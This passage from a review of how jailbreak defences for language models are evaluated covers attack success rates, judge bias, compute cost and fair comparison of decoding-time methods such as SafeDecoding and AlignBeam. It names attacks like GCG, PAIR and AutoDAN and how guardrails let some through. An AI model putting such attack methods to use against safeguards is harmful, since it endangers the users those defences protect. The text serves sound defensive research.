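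Either rate may be the right one to report, since the rate per answer describes what happens when somebody asks once and the "any success" rate describes a persistent attacker who can retry. Comparing one with the other would be misleading. Greedy decoding nearly always gives identical answers to a repeated request, so a defence tested that way would look better than an undefended model whose answers were sampled and counted under the "any success" rule. A defence might also lower the rate per answer while spreading the risk over more requests. Readers can calculate both rates if a paper publishes a label for every answer, but one sampled answer per request isn't enough to show what ten would have produced.

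### Judges that treat defences differently

Using one judge for every condition doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. For tests with one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes.

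In one of their examples, two systems both have an α of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of the responses correctly for each. The expected ASR is still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

This is a particular risk in tests of decoding-time methods, because they change how a model words its answers. Retokenization probably raised the ASR of Llama2 in this way, by producing more harmless answers without a refusal phrase. A method that makes the model open with an apology and then comply would have the opposite effect on a keyword judge. To check for this, authors need human labels for responses both with and without the defence. If TPR and FPR are known, the formula also allows a correction:

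α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the second system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. The correction is only as accurate as the human labels, and it becomes unstable when the judge is so poor that its TPR and FPR are close.

The prompts can be invalid too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large study and found that some were for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political category, only one of ten requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests raises its ASR without doing anything wrong, and readers will notice this only if they can see the requests.

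### The Perspective API

A scoring model that runs on a company's servers can change between experiments. The Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores the toxicity of texts from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Jigsaw updated the underlying model without announcing every change, and users could not go back to an earlier version.

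In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) measured how rescoring the same text changed published results. In February 2023, they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first is least toxic.

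Comparisons of toxicity-reduction methods had the same problem. The 2022 paper on UDDIA, a decoding-time method, took its results for competing methods from a paper published the year before. These methods included DExperts, GeDi and PPLM, which also work at decoding time. The main measure was the highest toxicity score among 25 answers to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs, UDDIA's result fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but UDDIA appeared more toxic relative to the other methods than it had in the original paper. The likely reason is that the competing methods had been scored with an older and generally stricter version of the API, which made UDDIA look better by comparison.

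Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all available outputs before comparing methods, and publishing the date of each score. Partial rescoring creates a new error. When they updated the output scores but kept the old division of prompts into toxic and non-toxic, models appeared less toxic than when they updated both.

These measurements will soon be impossible to repeat. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not help users move to a replacement. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) identifies 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models. Researchers who have access and kept their outputs can still rescore them with the final version this year. From January they will need a different scoring tool, whose scores will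 not be comparable with the old ones.

### What to release and how to rescore it

The run record for SafeDecoding pointed to a file of outputs. An entry in that file could look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "request_id": "advbench-017",
  "prompt_id": "advbench-017-gcg-vicuna",
  "sample": 1,
  "response": "responses/advbench-017-1.txt",
  "stop_reason": "end of answer",
  "labels": [
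    {"judge": "refusal phrases", "version": "list-2",
     "date": "2026-10-01", "label": "refusal"},
    {"judge": "model judge", "version": "exact checkpoint",
     "instructions": "rubric-3.txt", "date": "2026-10-01", "label": "compliant"},
    {"judge": "human rater A", "instructions": "guidelines-1.txt",
     "date": "2026-10-04", "label": "compliant"}
  ]
}
```

The request and the prompt have separate identifiers because several attacks may start from the same request. The sample number lets readers try different ways of aggregating the answers. The response should be complete and unedited, even if the judge received only part of it. Huang and colleagues judged only the first 512 tokens, which could miss harmful content later in a long answer. Bin Safi's judges received only the final answers of models that reason first, and seven of those answers were empty. Some judging runs recorded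 the empty answers as refusals and others as gibberish. If a filter replaced an answer with a stock refusal, the file should contain both texts.

For a model judge, authors should release the full instructions, the exact version, the decoding settings and the number of times it judged each response. Bin Safi found that the reference judge gave inconsistent labels to 12.1% of the Qwen2.5-7B responses when it judged each one three times, although the overall compliance rate moved by only 0.4 points. Authors should also release the script that turns labels into a rate, because Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

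To rescore an experiment, a second team gives the stored responses and the original requests to a new judge, adds the new labels next to the old ones and recalculates the rate for every condition. The team doesn't need the base model, the expert or the original graphics card. Because the responses are identical, any change in the rate comes from the scoring. The old labels should stay in the file, since a discontinued judge can't produce them again. For Llama2 with retokenization, somebody could read the 40% of responses that lacked a refusal phrase and check whether they were harmful, off topic or refusals worded differently.

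Rescoring can't repair a poor choice of prompts or recover text that the authors cut off. It also requires the responses, and authors may restrict access to harmful ones. Bin Safi published the identifiers, labels and instructions but restricts access to the responses. Anyone can recalculate the 0% and 19.9% figures, but only researchers with access can check which judge was more accurate.

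## Measuring and reporting compute costs

Stored answers let other researchers rescore an experiment, but they don't show how much computation it took to produce them. Cost matters for decoding-time methods because researchers often present them as a cheaper alternative to further training. The term can refer to three things:

- serving, which is the extra time, computation and memory for each request when the method is on
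- preparation, which covers training auxiliary models and choosing the method's settings
- experiments, which covers everything the researchers ran to get their results, including attacks, competing defences, judges and runs they discarded

A developer deciding whether to use a method needs to know the first two costs, and a team that wants to rerun the study also needs the third.

### Measures of serving cost

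A forward pass is one run of a model from input text to probabilities for the next token. In the first pass, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. Each later token requires another pass, which takes much less computation because the model caches its intermediate results for the earlier text.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | time from a request to the complete answer | how much of a change comes from a longer or shorter answer |
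| Time to first token | time until the first token of the answer appears | everything after that token |
| Throughput | tokens generated per second, often over many requests | how long one user waits |
| Forward passes | number of times each model runs | model size, prompt length, work outside the models |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | number of additions and multiplications | time spent moving data or waiting |
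| Peak memory | most memory in use at any moment | time |

Researchers define some speed measures differently. *CopyLoop* (2026), which tests a faster way to generate text, excludes prompt processing and the first token from its throughput but includes prompt processing in its request times. A safety method that does its extra work during prompt processing would seem to cause no slowdown if measured by that throughput.

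A single figure for FLOPs per token can hide a large difference between the compute needed to read a prompt and the compute needed to generate text. *WhiteMatter* (2026) counts the two separately for several small model designs. The standard design needed 0.142 billion operations per prompt token and 0.179 billion per generated token. A design called LCKV needed slightly fewer per generated token (0.173 billion) but 0.935 billion per prompt token, more than six times as many as the standard design.

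Time to first token matters most when a user watches the answer appear. Best-of-N can't show anything until it has generated and scored all N answers, so its time to first token is almost the same as its total latency.

### SafeDecoding's time ratio

Xu and colleagues measured the average token generation time ratio (ATGR), the average time per token with a defence divided by the average time without it. They used 10 prompts from each attack and 20 harmless ones.

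| Defence | Vicuna | Llama2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88× | 0.88× |
| Self-Reminder | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| Refusal example in the prompt (ICD) | 1.01× | 1.01× |
| Retokenization | 1.04× | 1.03× |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07× | 1.03× |
| Self-Examination | 1.18× | 1.45× |
| Paraphrase | 1.80× | 2.15× |

SafeDecoding added 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama2. Measuring time per token prevents a defence from seeming fast just because its refusals are short, but it doesn't show how long users wait for a whole answer. If Vicuna refuses in 30 tokens instead of writing 200 tokens of harmful text, the request finishes much sooner even though each token takes slightly longer. Attack prompts also made up most of the sample, whereas most real requests are presumably harmless.

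The perplexity filter runs GPT-2, a small older model, over the prompt and rejects text that looks unnatural. This adds work, so the ratio should be at least 1, but it is 0.88, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why. The rejected prompts may be the cause. With six attacks, the sample had 80 prompts, including 10 from GCG, the attack whose success rate the filter cut to 0%. If the filter rejected all 10, the program recorded almost no generation time for the stock refusals, and each prompt had equal weight, the average would fall to 70/80, or 0.875, which rounds to 0.88 for both models.

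Xu and colleagues avoided this problem for Self-Examination by timing the model's original response instead of the stock refusal, but they don't mention doing the same for the perplexity filter. The match could still be a coincidence. A file with the time for each prompt would show whether it is.

### Counting forward passes

An undefended model needs L passes to write an answer of L tokens. SafeDecoding also runs the expert for the first m tokens, so the number of passes grows by a factor of

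(L + m) / L

With m at 2, the factor is 1.01 for a 200-token answer and 1.10 for a 20-token refusal. The measured ratios of 1.07 and 1.03 would match answers of about 29 and 67 tokens, respectively. Refusals can be that short, but the formula also leaves out some work. The expert's first pass has to process the whole prompt, which takes longer than generating a single token, and the program has to compare the two models' lists of top tokens.

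The result also depends on how researchers average the ratios. For one answer of 20 tokens and one of 200, the average of the two factors is 1.055, but the total number of passes rises only from 220 to 224, a factor of 1.018. *CopyLoop* specifies that its speedups are ratios of totals. The definition of ATGR allows either calculation.

Other methods need very different numbers of passes. These are the counts for a 200-token answer, with invented settings for the last two methods:

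| Method | Base-model passes | Auxiliary-model passes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, m = 2 | 200 | 2 |
| Expert consulted at every token | 200 | 200 |
| ARGS, k = 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Best-of-N, N = 8 | 1,600 | 8 |

Best-of-8 doesn't necessarily take eight times as long, because a graphics card can generate the eight answers together.

Pass counts also don't show memory use. The weights of a model with seven billion parameters take about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, and a separate expert of the same size would need another 14 GB. SafeDecoding's expert can share the base model's weights and add only its small LoRA weights, but it still needs its own cache for the prompt. Loading the expert as a complete second model loses most of this saving.

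### Why arithmetic and elapsed time diverge

Anchored Decoding makes a language model less likely to copy protected text. At each token, it mixes the model's probabilities with those of a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It has a different purpose from SafeDecoding but requires the same kind of extra computation. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested it with models of 70 billion and 1.8 billion parameters on two Nvidia H200 cards. Two competing methods, CP-Fuse and TokenSwap, used the same pair, while RCAD runs the large model twice.

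| Method | Billion FLOPs per token | Time to first token | Slowdown in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 140 | 181 ms | 1.0× |
| Anchored Decoding | 143.6 | 196 ms | 1.1× |
| TokenSwap | 143.6 | 204 ms | 1.3× |
| CP-Fuse | 143.6 | 211 ms | 1.3× |
| RCAD | 280 | 224 ms | 2.0× |

Anchored Decoding needs an estimated 2.6% more FLOPs than the large model alone but runs about 10% slower. The two competing methods have the same FLOPs estimate and run about 30% slower. The estimate counts two operations per parameter for each token, so it can't reflect differences in how the methods combine the two models' probabilities.

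One general reason for such gaps is that a graphics card must read a model's weights from memory before it can use them. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) estimates the time for an operation as

time = max(FLOPs / FLOPs per second, bytes / bytes per second)

According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), an H200 can perform about 206 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Generating text for a single request requires only about one useful operation per byte, because each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and the card uses it for one multiplication and one addition. The card therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory. When it processes a prompt, it uses each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

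This doesn't fully explain the 10% slowdown, because the small model also adds only 2.6% to the weights. He and colleagues attribute the slowdown to memory traffic and synchronisation when the program combines the two models' outputs. Some of the running time also hardly depends on model size. Run alone, the small model took 80 ms to produce its first token, which is 44% of the large model's time, even though it has less than 3% as many parameters.

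A method can reduce arithmetic without increasing speed by as much. *Stopping Computation for Converged Tokens in Masked Diffusion-LM Decoding* (2026) studies models that fill in a text over several steps, and describes a method that skips tokens that have settled. The method cut FLOPs substantially, but in some settings the speedup was smaller, partly because tracking which tokens to skip adds a fixed overhead to each step.

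### When batch size changes the result

DNAlign (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's hidden states during generation to steer it towards safer answers. The paper reports how long DNAlign and RE-Control, an earlier method of the same kind, took on 1,000 samples with Qwen-7B.

| Method | Batch size 1 | Batch size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 51.1 min | 10.6 min |
| RE-Control | 71.5 min | 10.6 min |
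| DNAlign | 123.7 min | 12.4 min |

DNAlign took 2.4 times as long as the base model when processing one prompt at a time, but only 1.2 times as long when processing ten at once. The first figure would matter more to somebody running the model for one person, and the second to a developer with a busy server.

Batching can explain only part of the reduction in overhead. DNAlign's extra time fell from 72.7 minutes to 1.9, a factor of 38. Processing ten prompts together can cut the number of steps to a tenth at best, and a step for ten prompts shouldn't be faster than a step for one, so at least 7.3 extra minutes should have remained. RE-Control's extra time fell even more, from 20.5 minutes to less than 0.1. Either something else changed between the runs or the timings are very noisy. The section on inference time doesn't specify the graphics card or report any repeat runs, so readers can't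 tell which.

### Costs that the pass count misses

AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), uses a small safety-trained model to steer a larger one that has a different vocabulary. By default, it steers the first six tokens of three answers. The larger model then completes them, and a judge model picks the safest. With Llama-3.1-8B, a request took 16.9 seconds, compared with 3.3 without the method. A budget mode with one answer, three steered tokens and no judge takes about twice as long as the undefended model and keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

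Answers in these tests could be up to 150 tokens long. At that length, the default mode needs roughly three times as many passes as the undefended model but took five times as long. The difference is proportionally larger for the budget mode, which adds only three passes of the smaller model. Based on the pass count, it should take 1.02 times as long as the undefended model, but it took about twice as long.

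Translating between vocabularies is probably part of the reason. At each steered token, the program converts up to 50 candidate tokens from one vocabulary to the other, and a pass count doesn't include this work. In the default mode, steering after the first token took about 30% of the time but would account for only about 6% of the passes at full length. The default mode is worse for a user watching the screen than the factor of five suggests, because no text can appear until the judge has chosen an answer.

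Some of the published slowdowns don't match the published times. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the time rose from 5.6 to 25.8 seconds, a factor of 4.6, but the table gives 6.61×. This could be a typing error, or Chawla and colleagues may have averaged the ratios for individual requests. They disclose that they reconstructed the times for a finance model from its recorded slowdown and took the figures for RAIN, a competing method, from its own paper. The RAIN slowdown may not be comparable because it was measured on another team's machine.

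They also measured safety with three answers per request but accuracy on mathematical and medical questions with one. The accuracy loss of 0.4 percentage points therefore applies to the single-answer setting, and the fivefold slowdown applies to the three-answer setting. Researchers should report safety, usefulness and compute cost for the same setting.

### Timing a run

The first requests after a program starts can be slow because the software is still choosing kernels and filling caches. *FBS* (2026) therefore discards 20 warm-up runs and reports the median of 50 measured ones. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) uses five warm-up passes and alternates between the two models it compares, so any slowdown as the GPU heats up affects both about equally.

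By contrast, *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (2026) reports using no warm-up and timing each prompt once. This matters little for a total over a large dataset, but it could distort a comparison based on 20 prompts. Because the paper discloses its timing method, readers can judge the effect.

All three studies also synchronise with the card before stopping the timer. A program carries on after sending work to the card, so without synchronisation the timer may stop before the card has finished. *WhiteMatter* measures peak memory both from the device and from what PyTorch has reserved, and reports the larger figure.

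### Preparation and experiments

SafeDecoding is cheap to prepare because its expert needs so little training, although the cost of choosing α, m and c comes on top.

He et al. call their decoding strategy "training-free", but for the tests with Llama 3.1 they trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model to run alongside it. They trained this model from scratch on 169.5 billion tokens because existing models of this kind had different vocabularies. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating one, so training the small model took about as much arithmetic as running it for 509 billion generated tokens. Other teams can avoid this training by using the released model or a byte-level version of the method, which doesn't need a shared vocabulary.

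Tuning can also take a long time when each test is slow. Dang and colleagues varied DNAlign's step size and number of optimisation steps, using 1,000 samples. If a team tried ten values of each, and each combination took 12.4 minutes, the search would take about 21 hours.

Running the experiments often takes much more compute than preparation. AlignBeam's five main sets of harmful prompts contain about 2,300 to 2,500 prompts in total. At 16.9 seconds per prompt, one pass through them takes 11 to 12 GPU-hours (hours of use multiplied by the number of GPUs) for one model at one setting. Every additional seed, setting or competing defence adds to this total.

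Judge models that run on a company's servers cost researchers money instead of GPU-hours. In Xu and colleagues' main table, five of the eight prompt sets total 634 prompts. With two models and eight conditions, GPT-4 must rate 10,144 responses from those five sets alone. Because prices change, authors should report the number of calls and tokens as well as the amount they spent.

Reported compute totals should include failed and discarded runs. A team reproducing the experiments will probably have failed runs too, so a budget based only on the final runs would be too small.

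### A minimum cost report

A timing is hard to interpret without its measurement conditions. The table lists the minimum conditions to report, along with what Chawla and colleagues report for AlignBeam on Llama-3.1-8B. "Not stated" means their latency appendix omits the item.

| Item | AlignBeam |
|---|---|
| Hardware | one RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, 96 GB |
| Engine and version | transformers 4.47.1, torch 2.5.1 |
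| Precision | bfloat16 |
| Batch size | not stated |
| Prompt length | at most 200 tokens |
| Response length | at most 150 tokens |
| Warm-up runs | not stated |
| Repeats | not stated |
| Undefended run on the same machine | 3.3 s |
| Defended run | 16.9 s |

This is more detail than the other timings discussed here include, but it leaves out the batch size, which the DNAlign results show is important. Average lengths would be more useful than limits, because a defence can change how long answers are. The undefended run is essential because, without it, 16.9 seconds could mean either a slow method or a slow machine.

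Authors should also report the number of passes by each model, the peak memory, and the total GPU-hours and API spending for the study. Some conferences already ask about compute, and other teams need these figures to compare methods at equal compute or spending.

Some researchers may object that this is a lot of work for numbers that will be obsolete within a year. Engines do improve quickly, as Thinking Machines Lab's work on its kernels showed, and a faster engine can change even the ratio between defended and undefended runs. If the base model takes 20 ms per token and a method adds a fixed 2 ms, the slowdown is 1.10×. If a new engine halves the base model's time but not the added 2 ms, the slowdown becomes 1.20×.

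Counts of passes and tokens stay useful longer than timings because they depend more on the algorithm than on the machine. A reader in 2028 could combine them with the speed of a GPU from that year to get a rough estimate of elapsed time. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* gives some theoretical support for this, arguing that cutting the number of passes should reduce elapsed time by almost the same factor.

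That method can also make pass counts out of date, because it lets a model generate several tokens per pass. At four tokens per pass, a 200-token answer would need 50 passes, so SafeDecoding's two extra passes would add 4% instead of 1%. Most of the overhead in AlignBeam's budget mode also can't be predicted from pass counts. Researchers should therefore publish both pass counts and timings, since even an old timing can show that a program spends much of its time outside the models.

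## Comparing methods fairly

Every rate and every cost in a results table can be correct and the ranking can still mislead. Somebody who claims that one decoding-time method beats another is claiming that the method made the difference. This follows only if the rest of the experiment was the same for both, or close to it. A comparison is fair if it meets these conditions:

- both methods run on the same base model and answer the same prompts
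- the same judge scores both by the same rules
- an undefended run on those prompts serves as a control
- the researchers put comparable effort into tuning each method
- they compare the methods at matched operating points
- they state what each method costs and compare at similar cost

An operating point is one setting of a method's adjustable strength, along with the resulting safety, usefulness and compute use. Even careful papers fail to meet some of the conditions for a fair comparison, often for practical reasons.

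### One model, one set of prompts, one judge

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares existing methods on four open models under the same conditions. Two of the methods, ROSE and DoLa, work at decoding time. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that invites bad answers, and lowers the probability of tokens that the second run favours. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's later and earlier layers, and was designed to make answers more truthful. The table gives the share of harmful HarmBench requests that each model refused, with DoLa applied to the upper half of the layers.

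| Base model | Undefended | ROSE | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5% | 83.0% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% |

ROSE is well ahead on Mistral, but on both Llama 3.1 models it is well behind and does worse than no defence. Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe answers are hard to elicit from Llama 3 models, which would leave ROSE with little to subtract.

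The choice of prompts affects a comparison as much as the choice of model. In the team's tests of Llama-3.1-8B with GCG attack prompts, the attack success rate was 58% without a defence, 52% with DoLa and 14% with ROSE. With the same model and settings, ROSE did better than DoLa on these prompts but worse on plain requests. All these figures come from matching refusal phrases, so they share the weaknesses of that method of judging.

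Scoring two defences with different judges can make them appear to differ when they don't. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety evaluations of language models are too noisy to support many of the comparisons researchers draw from them. They had two widely used judge models score about 5.3 million responses and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The models in one of their comparisons were all derived from the same Mistral 7B.

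A single judge can also treat two defences differently, so Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new defence check at least a small sample of verdicts, such as 100, by hand.

### What the undefended model already does

With SafeDecoding, the attack success rate is 0% on six of the eight prompt sets that Xu and colleagues used with Llama2. Comparing these rates with the undefended model's shows how much of the result is due to SafeDecoding.

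| Prompt set | Undefended Llama2 | With SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 0% | 0% |
| Template | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 2% | 0% |
| HEx-PHI | 2% | 1% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 0% |
| PAIR | 18% | 4% |
| GCG | 32% | 0% |

Undefended Llama2 had no failures to prevent on three of the sets, and SafeDecoding changed the AutoDAN result by only one response out of 50. The evidence that SafeDecoding helps Llama2 therefore comes almost entirely from the last three rows. Vicuna is a better test because its undefended rates range from 8% to 100%.

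An undefended control can also show that a defence made results worse. On Template, Llama2's attack success rate was 0% undefended and 11% when the prompt was paraphrased. Without the control, 11% could look like a reasonable result. However, the mean harm score rose only from 1.06 to 1.10, so most of the increase in the success rate may come from harmless answers that lack a refusal phrase.

Tests on harmless prompts also need the undefended model as a control. In tests by Si and colleagues, Llama-2-7B refused 34% of the benign prompts in XSTest with DoLa applied to the lower half of its layers, and 40% with no defense. Without the control, the 34% could be mistaken for a serious fault in DoLa.

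### Refusals that the defence did not cause

When a defended model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the defence or from the model itself. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the share of refusals due to each when the defence is a guardrail, a filter that reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. They mainly tested guardrails on models that accept images as well as text, not decoding-time methods, but experiments on decoding-time methods have the same attribution problem.

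When a guardrail filters prompts, it is easy to measure how many refusals come from the guardrail and how many from the model. A blocked prompt never reaches the model and gets a fixed refusal sentence, so researchers can count exact copies of that sentence and have a judge count the model's own refusals among the remaining responses. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all refusals. Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for one text-only guardrail in front of two open models, with 100 prompts per test.

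| What the guardrail read | Blocks | Model's own refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request that an attacker would send | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

A typical results table would describe all three situations the same way. The last one can't happen in a real deployment, because a defender who could read the plain request would already have defeated the disguise.

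A guardrail's refusal rate can overstate how much it reduces attack success. In one of the tests in the middle row, the guardrail blocked 28 prompts, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%. Most of the blocked prompts would probably have failed anyway. Detecting this requires a run without the guardrail, so Zhang and colleagues report such baselines separately.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of guardrails, build a similar distinction into their evaluation framework, which covers security, efficiency and utility:

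- Security has two measures, the attack success rate and the "pass guardrail rate", which is the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through.
- Efficiency is the extra delay and the extra peak GPU memory compared with the model alone.
- Utility is the share of harmless queries that the guardrail wrongly flags or blocks.

In the test just described, 72% of attacks passed the guardrail and 48% succeeded, a difference due to the model. The framework is a good minimum for a results table, but it doesn't establish which method is better when one is more secure and the other has higher utility.

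Decoding-time methods have no pass rate because they produce no separate verdict. Researchers can instead compare the defended and undefended answers to each prompt and count how many changed from compliance to refusal. For two of Xu and colleagues' results, this count can be worked out from the published rates. On Vicuna under GCG, every attack succeeded without a defence, so SafeDecoding accounts for all 48 failed attacks. On Llama2, 16 of 50 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with it, so SafeDecoding accounts for 16 of the 50 failed attacks. The model resisted the other 34 without it.

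Zhang and colleagues found a parallel to the 99% case in the reference code for one defence, ECSO. The code builds every stage from a single prompt field, which can't hold both the attacker's text and the plain request. When the defence's internal steps received the plain request, the largest measured benefit was 63 percentage points. When they received the text an attacker would send, it was 3 points and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues checked several other code bases and found the same hazard in some, but no other published result that it had inflated.

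A team testing best-of-N could mistakenly give the reward model the benchmark's plain request instead of the attack prompt. A run record should therefore state which text each auxiliary model received.

### Tuning budgets

Researchers usually try several settings of a method and report the best. Each additional setting is another chance of a good result, so a method tested with forty settings has an advantage over one tested with four.

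Suppose each setting of a method is equally likely to give an attack success rate of 4%, 8%, 12% or 20%. A team that tries one setting at random will get 11% on average. The expected best of n independent tries is

E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≥ v)ⁿ − P(V > v)ⁿ]

where V is the rate from one try and the sum runs over the possible rates v. The bracket is the probability that v is the lowest rate found. This gives 7.8% for two tries and 5.5% for four. The method looks twice as good after four tries as after one, although nothing about it has changed.

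Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed in 2019 that language-processing researchers plot the expected best result against the number of settings tried, instead of reporting only the final result. With one curve per method, a reader can compare two methods at the same number of tries. The curves may cross if one method works reasonably well at almost any setting and the other is better only after extensive tuning.

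Treating methods equally is difficult. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, compared ways of rescaling a reward model's scores before using them in ARGS and a related decoding method. They searched for the reward strength that worked best with unscaled scores, then used it for every variant. The table shows which settings remained adjustable and the average reward with ARGS and Llama 3 8B on one dataset, where the base model alone scored −0.24.

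| Variant | What it does to the scores | Adjustable settings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | nothing | reward strength | 1.87 |
| Minmax | stretches them to run from 0 to B | B | 1.84 |
| Meanstd | subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation | none | 0.37 |
| SRS (the paper's own) | pushes them towards 0 or B around a threshold | B and sharpness | 2.04 |

Meanstd was at a disadvantage here. Subtracting the mean shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to changing the reward strength. If the standard deviation is 4, Meanstd is the unscaled method at a quarter of the strength. Wang and colleagues attribute Meanstd's poor results to the lack of a bound on the scores, but the cause may just be that nobody tuned its strength.

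The comparison with the unscaled method is more convincing, because the fixed strength was the best one for the unscaled method. The lead over Minmax falls between these two in how convincing it is, since SRS had two settings to search and Minmax had one. All of these comparisons use reward, not attack success.

Leaving competing methods at their default settings is the more common shortcut. Xu and colleagues varied α, m and c for SafeDecoding, but took the retokenization rate from an earlier paper and gave the ICD defence a single refusal example. Defaults can fail badly on a new model. Si and colleagues mostly kept to the original implementations, including for SEA, a method that edits internal activations. With the truthfulness version of SEA, Llama-3.1-70B refused none of the harmful requests and its MT-Bench score was 1.0, compared with 8.95 undefended, which suggests that it was no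 longer producing usable text. This result shows that those settings don't transfer, but not how well SEA could work with better ones. Si and colleagues also attribute SEA's failure on the smaller Llama 3.1 model to settings that don't transfer.

For each method, authors should report:

- the range of every setting and how many combinations they tried
- the prompts they used for tuning, which should not be the test prompts
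- the rule for choosing the winner, such as lowest attack success with over-refusal below 10%
- the total computation
- the results of all tries, including the bad ones

Researchers are tempted to tune slow methods on fewer prompts, which makes the results less precise. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.9 with 1,000. A team that tunes one method on 100 prompts and another on 1,000 is more likely to pick a poor setting for the first. Cutting the number of test prompts for every method is less of a problem. Wang and colleagues went from 1,000 prompts to 600 for a compute-intensive 27-billion-parameter model, reported the change, and compared all variants under that reduced setup.

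### Which rivals, and whose numbers

When evaluating SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues left out defences that at least double the generation time. This limit is defensible, since few developers would accept a much slower model, but it restricts any claim of better performance to the faster defences, and a slower one may still outperform SafeDecoding.

The rule is also unclear. Paraphrasing took 2.15 times as long on Llama2 but is still in the table, perhaps because its average over the two models is just under 2. The paper also doesn't list the defences that the rule excluded. Si and colleagues likewise dropped methods that repeatedly rewrite an answer, such as RAIN, because these were too slow in their tests. If both papers listed the omitted methods with a rough time for each, readers with a larger budget would know what to look up.

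Researchers must then choose between copying a rival's published results and rerunning the method. Copying takes little work but is risky. Beyer and colleagues attacked undefended Llama-3.1-8B with GCG under several set-ups that a competent researcher might choose.

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face chat template | 85% |
| Meta's chat template | 77% |
| Meta's template, 8-bit weights | 71% |
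| No system prompt | 47% |

If the undefended rate is 85% in one paper and 71% in another, a 14-point difference between their defended rates could come from the set-up alone. Copying results from another paper is reasonable only when the run records match, including the judge and the exact prompts.

Papers often evaluate on different sets of prompts. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, frequently without documenting how they chose them. Using a subset saves computation for one team, but later teams then have to rerun every competing method on their own subset. These reruns can take a lot of computation, since the GCG attack needs 256,000 forward passes per prompt with default settings.

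Beyer and colleagues propose that every new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, and that authors use the full set for their main claims. They warn that reviewers may start accepting results from the subset as sufficient. Xu and colleagues reduced the computation needed for evaluation in another way, by publishing the attack prompts they had generated with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. But a fixed prompt set cannot show that a defence is robust to adaptive attackers, who can keep searching for a prompt that defeats it.

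Rerunning a rival's method introduces its own bias, because a team knows its own method better and has little reason to spend a week finding out why the rival's performs badly. A sensible precaution is to reproduce one of the rival's published results in the original set-up before moving to the new one, and to report both the published and reproduced numbers. A discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. Si and colleagues, for example, got weaker results from DoLa than those originally reported, and think the likely reason is that the original tests included worked examples in the prompt and theirs did not.

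### Matched operating points

On Llama2, ICD had a 0% attack success rate on all eight prompt sets. SafeDecoding matched it on six, but had rates of 4% under PAIR and 1% on HEx-PHI. ICD also cut the model's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 3.96, whereas SafeDecoding cut it only to 6.07. Most developers would prefer SafeDecoding, but Xu and colleagues tested only one setting of each method, so their results can't show whether a milder version of ICD would have kept the model both safe and useful.

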